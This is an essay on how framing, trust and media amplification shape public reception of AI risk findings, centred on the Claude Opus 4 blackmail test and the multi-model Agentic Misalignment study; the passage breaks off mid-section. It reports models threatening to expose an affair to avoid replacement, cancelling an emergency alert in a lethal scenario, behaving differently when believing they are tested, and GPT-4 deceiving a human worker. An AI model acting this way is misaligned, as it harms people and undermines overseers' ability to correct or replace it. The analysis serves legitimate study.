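# How framing and context shape the reception of AI risk findings

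## Framing, context and trust in the reading of risk

Risk communication is the study and practice of informing people about dangers they cannot easily judge for themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists, geographers and sociologists have studied how the public responds to nuclear power, chemicals, contaminated food and disease, and they have repeatedly found that the size of a risk explains only part of the response. The response also depends on the wording and source of the message, the events around it and the reader's beliefs. The same is true of findings about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). When the developer Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, some readers were alarmed, some saw a sign of careful testing, and others dismissed the report as marketing.

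Anthropic published that result in a system card, the report a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Much of a system card consists of results from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator writes a set of tasks or scenarios, runs the model on them (often many times), scores each output by a fixed rule and counts how often a given behaviour occurs. The resulting rate depends on the instructions the model received, the tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on and what the evaluator counted as a success. A rate of 40% may mean two runs in five or 400 in 1,000, so the denominator (the total number of cases) matters too. Developers usually write their own system cards, so they choose which of their tests to describe and at what length.

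The context of a finding is whatever a reader needs or uses to interpret it: the test conditions, comparison figures, the source, the timing and the reader's own beliefs. Published evaluations often supply too little of it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. In 75% of cases, researchers reported results without any estimate of variability, which can hide differences in risk. By a common legal rule of thumb, a hiring tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. In the paper's example, two tools both average a ratio of 0.85, above that threshold, but the chance of an unfair outcome is over 60% greater for the tool whose ratio varies more. The review covers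 one narrow field, and tests for other dangers may be reported better or worse.

### Two kinds of framing

Framing means choosing which words, comparisons or aspects of a fact to present. It can change how people respond without changing the fact. In equivalence framing, a writer states the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". In emphasis framing, a writer stresses one aspect of an issue over another, such as the possibility that AI causes human extinction rather than the possibility that it destroys jobs.

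How to interpret a changed response depends on whether the two framings give the same information. Someone who accepts an operation described as having 90% survival but refuses it when told it has 10% mortality is being inconsistent in a way that is hard to defend. A reader who worries more after an article about extinction than after one about jobs has received different information, and may be responding sensibly to it.

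The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the standard demonstration of equivalence framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they gave students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia a short questionnaire about an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a separate group read descriptions in terms of lives lost.

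| Wording | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people dead | 22% | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths | 78% |

Both rows describe the same options. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and the gamble saves an average of 200 people in either row. Yet respondents preferred the certain option by nearly three to one in the first row and the gamble by more than three to one in the second. Tversky and Kahneman also observed this reversal among university faculty and physicians.

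Their explanation comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are less sensitive to changes further from that point. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths. The wording sets the reference point, because "saved" invites a comparison with everyone dying and "die" a comparison with everyone living.

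The effect has held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the report of the "Many Labs" project, tested 13 known psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American and 11 from other countries. The disease problem was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. The researchers replaced the United States with each sample's own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease. The size of an effect depended far more on which effect was tested than on the place or the sample. Another of the ten concerned a pair of questions from 1941. 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them.

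The disease problem's implications for human reason are less settled. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when he made the numbers explicitly exact, though other psychologists have since disputed the result. A related study, *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), varies the descriptions, probabilities and expected values with a Chinese sample. If Mandel is right, part of the effect attributed to wording comes from missing information, and the two can be hard to separate even in a problem a few lines long.

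A less famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is closer to the problem of reading an AI test. They described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who got past that stage could have either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Another group was offered the same prospects in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. People facing the two-stage game had reasoned as though they were already past the first stage, which Tversky and Kahneman called the pseudocertainty effect. A reader of an AI evaluation can make the same mistake, because the rate of misbehaviour in a scenario applies only if the scenario arises, and the rate alone does not show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

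### Dread, signals and trust

Tversky and Kahneman defined a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. They held that the frame depends partly on how the choice is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and characteristics. A separate line of research has studied what people bring to their judgments of technological risks.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, and how well science understands it. The ratings clustered on two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk was high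 when people feared the consequences at gut level and expected them to be catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risk was high when a hazard was new, involuntary, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. Slovic, whose later work popularized the scheme, also found that lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits belonged to the dread dimension.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 items had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread and uncertainty still accounted for it, with dread now carrying more weight. On a scale that gave the least risky item a 10, participants put nuclear power at 64 and motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill and injure many more people every year. Only handguns, at 77, ranked above nuclear power. The sample was small,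 and the list of technologies dates from the 1970s. Still, advanced AI has several of the features that the two dimensions describe: it is new, specialists do not fully understand it, most people have no say in its development, and some of its developers speak of catastrophe. News about it will probably draw a stronger response than its record of harm so far would explain.

That stronger response is more than simple error, because most people also consider what an event suggests about the future, while a technical risk assessment multiplies the event's probability by the number of people it harms. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-authored, uses the term "signal value" for how far people take an event as a sign of larger risks to come, apart from the harm it did. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance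 because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control.

Events other than accidents can also signal risk to the public. Kasperson and colleagues listed several events with the message that people may draw from each. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may infer that the managers are hiding something. When scientists dispute a study, people may infer that the experts do not understand the hazard. The most awkward example for anyone who publishes safety results is a regulator's announcement that a contaminant poses very little risk compared with other risks. The public may take this to mean that the managers do not care about the people who will suffer. A comparison meant as context can thus do harm when it comes from a source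 that people already doubt.

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. He asked students how much various imaginary news events would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a local nuclear plant, and the bad events moved them much more than the good ones. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. As the title suggests, prior beliefs may contribute to the asymmetry, since people who already dislike a technology may give bad news more weight because it agrees with them. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, also found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. The principle therefore seems sound as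 a tendency, but its strength will differ between audiences.

People can also respond differently to the same words depending on who they think the source is. In a 1936 study, Americans agreed more with a sentence praising occasional rebellion when they believed Thomas Jefferson had written it than when they believed Lenin had. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* confirmed the effect with George Washington and Osama bin Laden as the supposed speakers. Some of this effect is surely bias, as psychologists often say, but Jefferson and Lenin would plausibly mean different things by "rebellion", so a reader who considers the speaker is using evidence about what the sentence means.

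### How a message grows or shrinks on its way

Few people read a system card, and most hear of its contents from a journalist, a colleague or a social media post. Kasperson and colleagues' framework describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken a risk message as they pass it on, a process called the social amplification of risk. The framework borrows the idea of a signal that passes from a source through transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter, or "amplification station", strengthens some parts of the message, weakens others, adds or deletes material, and sends a new message on. The stations include the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, public agencies, and networks of friends and co-workers.

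The framework has two stages. During the transfer of information, four properties of the coverage matter most: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols it calls up. Volume matters whether or not the coverage is accurate, and balance may not help much, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can offset frightening ones. During the response stage, people interpret what they have heard through mental shortcuts, group loyalties, signal value and stigma, and then they act. The consequences of their actions set off further rounds of the process. For example, after bacteria turned up in a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of it. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

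The framework's central example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The accident released so little radioactivity that probably nobody will die from it, yet it devastated the plant's operator, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. The opposite process, attenuation, is just as common. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were well-documented causes of death when the framework was written, but the public was relatively calm about them.

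Assessors can filter information about a risk before others communicate it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency examined ethylene dibromide, a chemical used on soil and grain. Public anxiety about food and groundwater was high, and the agency concentrated on those routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. As a result, politicians, reporters and citizens heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air, without any later communicator needing to distort the findings.

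Kasperson and colleagues offered their framework as a fledgling scheme that does not predict which risks will be amplified and which will fade. It also has a conceptual weakness. Amplification requires a baseline, and although they deny that there is a "true" risk apart from a socially distorted one, their examples use the experts' assessment as the baseline. For AI, that baseline is often missing because experts disagree widely. The basic mechanism does have experimental support. Moussaïd and colleagues (2015), whose work Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe and extend, had people pass a message on a controversial subject along a chain and observed that the perceived risk grew as it was passed on.

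### Cultural cognition and its critics

Social amplification explains how a message can reach different groups at different strengths. It is less useful for explaining why two people disagree more after reading the same article, even when they are equally able to follow it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, proposed that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. He called this cultural cognition. Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to admire commerce and industry and so resist claims that industry endangers the public, while egalitarian communitarians tend to suspect industry and find such claims easy to believe.

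The best-known result concerns climate change. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of about 1,500 American adults. Respondents with more scientific knowledge and more skill with numbers rated the risk slightly lower on average, whereas they should have rated it higher if doubt came from a poor grasp of science. As literacy and numeracy increased, concern rose a little among egalitarian communitarians and fell among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups was widest among the most capable respondents. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but may greatly affect their standing among friends and colleagues. People who reason well can use that skill to defend the position their group expects of them.

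In *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study reasoning and misinformation, replied that such data could appear even if nobody were biased. Political identity is correlated with prior beliefs about the issue itself. When Democrats and Republicans judge the same study differently, the cause may therefore be political loyalty or different prior beliefs about what is likely. Someone whose existing beliefs give her good reason to doubt a claim also has reason to suspect a study that supports it, as most readers would suspect a study reporting a perpetual-motion machine.

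*Bayesian or Biased?* (2020) tested this more directly. The study measured what Americans believed about politically charged questions, gave them imperfect but informative signals about the answers, and measured their beliefs again. It then compared each person's change in belief with the change that probability theory prescribes. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the prescribed change, and there was little sign that they used their ability to deviate from it toward their party's position.

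A narrower form of Kahan's thesis is still compatible with this: group loyalty may have shaped people's prior beliefs, and their choice of whom to trust, long before any experiment began. Kahan himself places the bias in how people weigh new evidence, with motivated reasoners crediting a study because its conclusion suits their group, whatever its merits. The climate survey cannot distinguish between the two accounts because it measured people's beliefs at one moment, not how those beliefs changed. A split between camps over AI findings therefore does not by itself show that either camp is reasoning badly.

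### One warning, two reasonable readers

Bayes' rule, which describes how a belief should change with new evidence, shows how far honest disagreement can go. In its simplest form, the new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an AI firm warns the public that its new model is dangerous. Before the warning, two readers each thought there was a 10% chance that it was. Both think there is a 90% chance that the firm would issue such a warning if the model were dangerous. They disagree only about what the firm would do with a safe model. The trusting reader thinks there is a 10% chance it would still issue the warning, perhaps by mistake. The wary reader thinks warnings make good publicity and puts the chance at 60%.

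| | Trusting reader | Wary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the warning | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of a warning if the model is dangerous | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a warning if the model is safe | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of the warning | 9 | 1.5 |
| Belief after the warning | 50% | about 14% |
| Belief after independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 | 90% | 60% |

The result can be checked by counting 100 hypothetical models, ten of them dangerous. The firm issues warnings about nine of the dangerous models. On the trusting reader's assumptions, it also issues warnings about nine of the 90 safe models, so half of all warnings are true. On the wary reader's assumptions, it issues warnings about 54 of the safe models, so only nine warnings in 63, or about 14%, are true. Neither reader has misread the warning or made an error of logic. Better phrasing from the firm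 would do little to bring their estimates closer, since the wary reader doubts that a warning from the firm is strong evidence of danger.

Independent evidence has a larger effect. Suppose an outside laboratory with no stake in the firm tests the model and gets a result that both readers consider nine times more probable if the model is dangerous than if it is not. The trusting reader's odds that the model is dangerous rise from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. The wary reader's odds rise from 1:6 to 3:2, or 60%. Both now think the model is more likely dangerous than not. However, the wary reader would be right to give the result less weight if the laboratory relied on the firm's data, or if the firm chose which laboratory's result to release.

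On the same assumptions, a firm's silence is also evidence about the danger. Had the firm issued no warning, the trusting reader's belief in danger would have dropped from 10% to about 1%, and the wary reader's to a little under 3%. Readers who trust a firm's warnings will therefore also be more reassured by its silence, which is a reason to be careful about trusting them.

People who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, a pattern known as the asymmetry of trust, may be weighing the evidence about right. Honest and dishonest firms alike go long stretches with nothing going wrong, so another quiet month has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should barely change anyone's trust. The discovery that a firm concealed an accident is far more probable if the firm is dishonest, so it should reduce trust much more.

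Some beliefs are still better founded than others. The wary reader's 0.6 is a claim about how the firm behaves, and how often the firm has warned of danger and how often that danger proved real are evidence for or against it. A reader who would keep to 0.6 whatever that record contained would be showing the bias that Kahan describes. Disagreement over a finding about AI risk therefore raises three questions that need answers before anyone can attribute it to framing. The first is what information the reader lacked, such as the test conditions, the denominator or a comparison figure. The second is who was speaking, and whether that source would have given the same message if the danger were not real. The third is what the reader already believed about the technology and the people who build it.

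## The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card, which describes the blackmail test in three paragraphs. The testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to company emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, the testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

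The famous 84% blackmail rate comes from a version of this scenario in which the emails say the new system shares the old model's values and is more capable. Blackmail was more frequent when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic did not give a rate for that version or say how many runs the 84% was based on. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer in a noticeable share of runs, but less often than Opus 4.

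Anthropic built the scenario so that Opus 4 could only resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. According to the same passage, Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, and the testers had to remove that option to get the extreme behaviour.

Overall, Anthropic found concerning behaviour in Opus 4 "along many dimensions", but did not think this amounted to a major new risk. Its reasons were that the model had no coherent harmful tendencies, generally preferred to behave safely and was poor at pursuing a harmful aim on its own. It judged Opus 4 about as likely as earlier models to misbehave, but added that a more capable model with more powerful tools might still pose somewhat more risk. The same chapter reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had examined an early version and advised Anthropic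 not to deploy it at all. Anthropic put most of Apollo's results down to a fault that made the early version too obedient to harmful instructions. It believed it had since fixed this, but had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Readers could therefore find grounds for both alarm and reassurance within ten pages of each other.

### What the 84% is a percentage of

Anthropic also described extreme actions such as blackmail as rare and difficult to elicit. This is compatible with a blackmail rate of 84%, because that rate covers only runs of a scenario that testers wrote, while "rare" refers to everything the model does.

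If a company's email assistant handled 10 million sessions a year and attempted blackmail in 84% of those that exactly matched the situation Anthropic built, the number of attempts would depend on how often that situation arose.

| How often the situation arises | Situations per year | Expected blackmail attempts per year | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 1,000 | 840 | 0.0084% |
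| Once in a million sessions | 10 | about 8 | 0.000084% |
| Once in 100 million sessions | 0.1 | 0.084, or one in 12 years | 0.00000084% |

The test result is the same in every row, while the number of attempts differs by a factor of 10,000. More generally, the overall rate of blackmail is a sum over all the situations a model may meet:

P(blackmail) = Σ P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

Anthropic measured how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in one situation. It had no figure for how likely that situation was to arise, and the overall chance of blackmail also depends on countless other situations. Most of them surely add almost nothing to it, because in most offices an assistant facing replacement has somebody to appeal to and no scandal to exploit.

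A reader who takes 84% as the chance that Claude will turn on its user is assuming that the situation in the test is certain to arise. This is the pseudocertainty effect from Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game. Dismissing the result because the scenario is far-fetched assumes that the situation never arises, which the test doesn't support either. The number of sessions also matters, because if the situation arose in one session in a million, 10 billion sessions would produce 8,400 blackmail attempts at the 84% rate.

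### The same test on sixteen models

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* supplied some of the context the system card lacked. The study ran a more detailed version of the scenario on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an email-monitoring agent at a fictional firm, Summit Bridge. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and intends to shut Alex down that afternoon.

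The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether the system prompt gave it a goal, usually to serve American interests, that clashed with the firm's new direction. When Alex did not face replacement, the emails made that clear. The researchers ran each model 100 times per version and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 classify the transcripts with the help of some simple text matching.

| Model | Blackmail with replacement and goal conflict | With replacement only | With neither |
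|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In May, the blackmail finding looked like a fault in one company's product. By June, after a comparison of 16 models, it looked like something most leading models would do under enough pressure. It matters just as much that none of the 16 blackmailed anybody when there was no threat and no conflict of goals, although they could still read the compromising emails.

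The table is a poor guide to which developer's models are safest. The researchers developed the scenario on two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, repeatedly revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. They did not search for scenarios that would elicit such behaviour from other companies' models in particular. They also ruled out alternatives to blackmail by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who might succeed Johnson agreed with him.

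Anthropic stated the test's limits in the main text. Models had to choose between failure and harm, while real workplaces offer more options. The prompts also placed the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use all of them. Anthropic knew of no case of blackmail in real use at the time, and wrote that the research did not suggest models blackmail people spontaneously.

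When the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, it stated that it was in 64.8% of 500 runs and blackmailed in only 6.5% of those. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. Artificial tests may therefore understate the danger, although, as Anthropic acknowledged, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour. Separately, telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% of runs.

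### How the finding travelled

The press covered the system card well before the June study appeared. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, did not mention a test. The article mentioned a scenario with fictional emails but omitted the 84% figure, the instruction about long-term consequences and the lack of a third option. It also reported that the model had started with less drastic efforts, but not that the testers had made sure such efforts could not work.

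Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, gave nearly all the conditions, including the model's two options, and described the test as "highly contrived". Its headline, however, did not indicate that the engineer was fictional. The technology site Notebookcheck specified in its headline that the 84% rate applied to "self-preservation tests", which was enough to let readers know that the situation had been arranged.

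Headlines explain only part of the difference in reactions, since people who had the details also disagreed. The software developer Simon Willison read the card itself, and his *System Card* (2025) recommended it to anyone looking for "enjoyable hard science fiction". Jan Leike, who heads safety work at Anthropic, told Axios that results like these showed the need for safety testing, though he thought the finished model was in good shape. His job gives him an obvious interest in both claims.

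People who follow AI safety closely argued about the prompt, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their comments in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. One commentator, Wyatt Walls, ran a test suggesting that the self-preserving behaviour in the June study depended on a single line of the system prompt, about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thought one could either object that the line was an obvious hint or worry that many real prompts will be just as carelessly written. Another commentator answered "Meh", with a mock dialogue in which a researcher denies having told the AI to care only about its goal. Mowshowitz doubted that such prompting was always necessary to produce the behaviour, and argued that people will routinely prompt models this way anyway. These readers largely agreed about the experiment but disagreed about how often its conditions will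 occur in real use, which Anthropic had not measured.

People who suspected that the test was designed for effect gained some support in March 2026. Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who had told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something concrete, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about such risks. This is deliberate emphasis framing, aimed at policymakers rather than customers.

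Given this admission, the existence of a memorable result should count as only weak evidence that the model is dangerous in ordinary use, because a team that keeps revising a scenario until it gets such a result will probably get one either way. The admission doesn't undermine the counts themselves, which a sceptic can check by rerunning the scenario with the code Anthropic published.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described a social media backlash over another result in the system card, the model's tendency in some tests to report its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people said such results made them distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Goldman called the company "transparent" and worried that the reaction would lead other developers to publish less. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google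 had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

Those examples predate the Opus 4 card, so its reception cannot have caused them, but they show why candour may hurt a developer. Anthropic was also at a disadvantage because readers had no published blackmail rates for other companies' models to compare with Claude's. The June study removed much of that disadvantage by testing competitors' models too. It is harder to establish whether the episode made any developer more secretive, since a firm that withholds a finding is unlikely to say why.

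### An old result as breaking news

In February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI and other social media accounts circulated a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at the Sydney Dialogue conference the year before. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) reported that in the clip McGregor described how Claude reacted to the prospect of shutdown, and said yes when asked whether it had been ready to kill. NDTV called this a "startling new revelation" and wrote of Claude "planning the murder" of an engineer.

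McGregor was probably referring to a part of *Agentic Misalignment* that had been public since June 2025. In that scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. The model can cancel the automatic alert to emergency services, but has been instructed to do so only for false alarms. Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when it had no motive, because it might have misunderstood the scenario. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and less likely than the blackmail scenario. It was meant to test whether models treat some acts as off limits under any pressure, and most of the models did not.

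"Planning the murder" is a poor description of that experiment, in which the testers wrote an emergency that the model could exploit, though a fair description would still be disturbing. McGregor's "yes" was probably accurate, but NDTV explained the blackmail scenario and its fictional emails without mentioning the server room, so readers could not tell what her answer referred to, how many runs it covered or which version of Claude was involved.

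The timing also gave it a meaning it did not have in June. Mrinank Sharma, whom NDTV described as Anthropic's AI safety lead, had resigned two days before one widely shared post of the clip, with a letter warning that the "world is in peril". NDTV presented the two events together. As Kasperson and colleagues described, some people take such a resignation as a sign of concealment, and to them an old test result can look like what was being concealed.

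Three months later, Anthropic published an explanation of the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possibilities. Some part of the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have spilled over into it, or the safety training might have had gaps. The paper mainly favours the third. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools such as an email account. The researchers believe that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on its initial training on huge quantities of text. They think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might, most likely drawing on science fiction.

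They had some evidence for this. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the Claude character. Further training on documents about the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and on stories of admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve blackmail. In other experiments, training on examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

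This is decent evidence about what reduces the behaviour but weaker evidence about its cause, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The researchers also experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so applying the explanation to Opus 4 is an inference.

Anthropic gave a shorter version on the social network X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and that its later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. Both versions mention the internet text and Anthropic's training, but the long one presents a gap in that training as the main finding, while the short one emphasizes what other people wrote. The headline mentions only the online narratives.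 This is a clear example of emphasis framing, because a reader who saw just the headline would come away with a different idea of who was responsible.

The post also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models did. A score of zero in a single scenario therefore needs to be interpreted as carefully as a score of 84%.

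### Lessons from a chimp

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, objected to the test's methodology. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examined the evidence that AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers grew attached to their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

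Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence on AI scheming because they take the danger seriously. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on *Agentic Misalignment*, welcomed the criticism in an online reply and conceded much of it.

Hubinger most readily accepted the complaint about anecdotes. The leading example is a story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model deceived a human worker to get past a test that screens out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had done the web browsing for the model. Hubinger agreed that nobody should use a story like this to estimate how likely a failure is, though he thought a single case could still prove that something is possible. He was less willing to blame researchers for press coverage, since it is hard to predict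 which finding will catch the public's attention. The blackmail study provides stronger evidence than the GPT-4 story, with a hundred runs per condition and public code.

Summerfield and colleagues also argued that studies of scheming often lack a proper control condition. Perfect conduct is the wrong baseline because models make random errors that have nothing to do with malice. The blackmail study again holds up fairly well, since blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. But the study does not rule out a simpler explanation, that a model given two conflicting instructions may alternate between them whatever the subject. The same behavior would not seem threatening if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. To distinguish this inconsistency from anything more sinister, researchers would need to test the same conflict in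 a harmless scenario.

Hubinger defended *Agentic Misalignment* by arguing that controls are essential for estimating how often a model misbehaves but matter less for some other purposes. The study was red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, and it tested the claim that the model always behaves as its developer specifies. One counterexample refutes that claim, however odd the circumstances. This logic is sound, but it does not explain why the study reported percentages, since a refutation needs only one run. The rates are useful for comparing conditions and remedies, but in a headline, a figure like 96% can easily be read as a measure of how the model tends to behave, a reading Hubinger says the study was not designed to support.

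In discussing theory, Summerfield and colleagues singled out the blackmail study. They argued that its scenario seemed crafted to produce unethical behaviour and therefore reveals little about what models would do in less contrived conditions. They added that Anthropic had admitted this in its supplementary materials. Hubinger objected to the word "admit", with some justification, because the body of the study describes the forced choice and the artificial prompts. The criticism still holds, however, because Anthropic's disclosure of these limits does not show how models would behave in less contrived conditions.

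Hubinger and Summerfield's group disagreed most sharply over wording. Summerfield and colleagues objected to mentalistic language, which describes models as having beliefs, desires and intentions. One of their examples is the claim in *Agentic Misalignment* that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. Hubinger replied that avoiding such language would make papers much harder for the public to follow, with no scientific benefit. He also argued that if a model plays characters, the character people usually deal with, the helpful assistant, can have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense.

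Anthropic's 2026 explanation, on which Hubinger is a named author, brings the two sides closer than they seemed. A model that treats a prompt as the start of a dramatic story is behaving much like the actor in the comparison. That weakens the idea that the model has a settled wish to survive. The consequences are still worrying, because a model with a real email account would send a real threat, unlike an actor holding a prop.

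Summerfield and colleagues also anticipated the reply that people should accept weaker evidence for scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answered that the size of a danger must not change how one assesses the evidence. This seems right about what to believe, but it leaves open how much precaution to take when everyone agrees the evidence is weak. Much of the dispute among readers of the blackmail test is about this second question.

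### Whether mentalistic wording moves readers

The dispute over wording raises the factual question of whether readers think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The researchers assembled the packets from published articles and edited them into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

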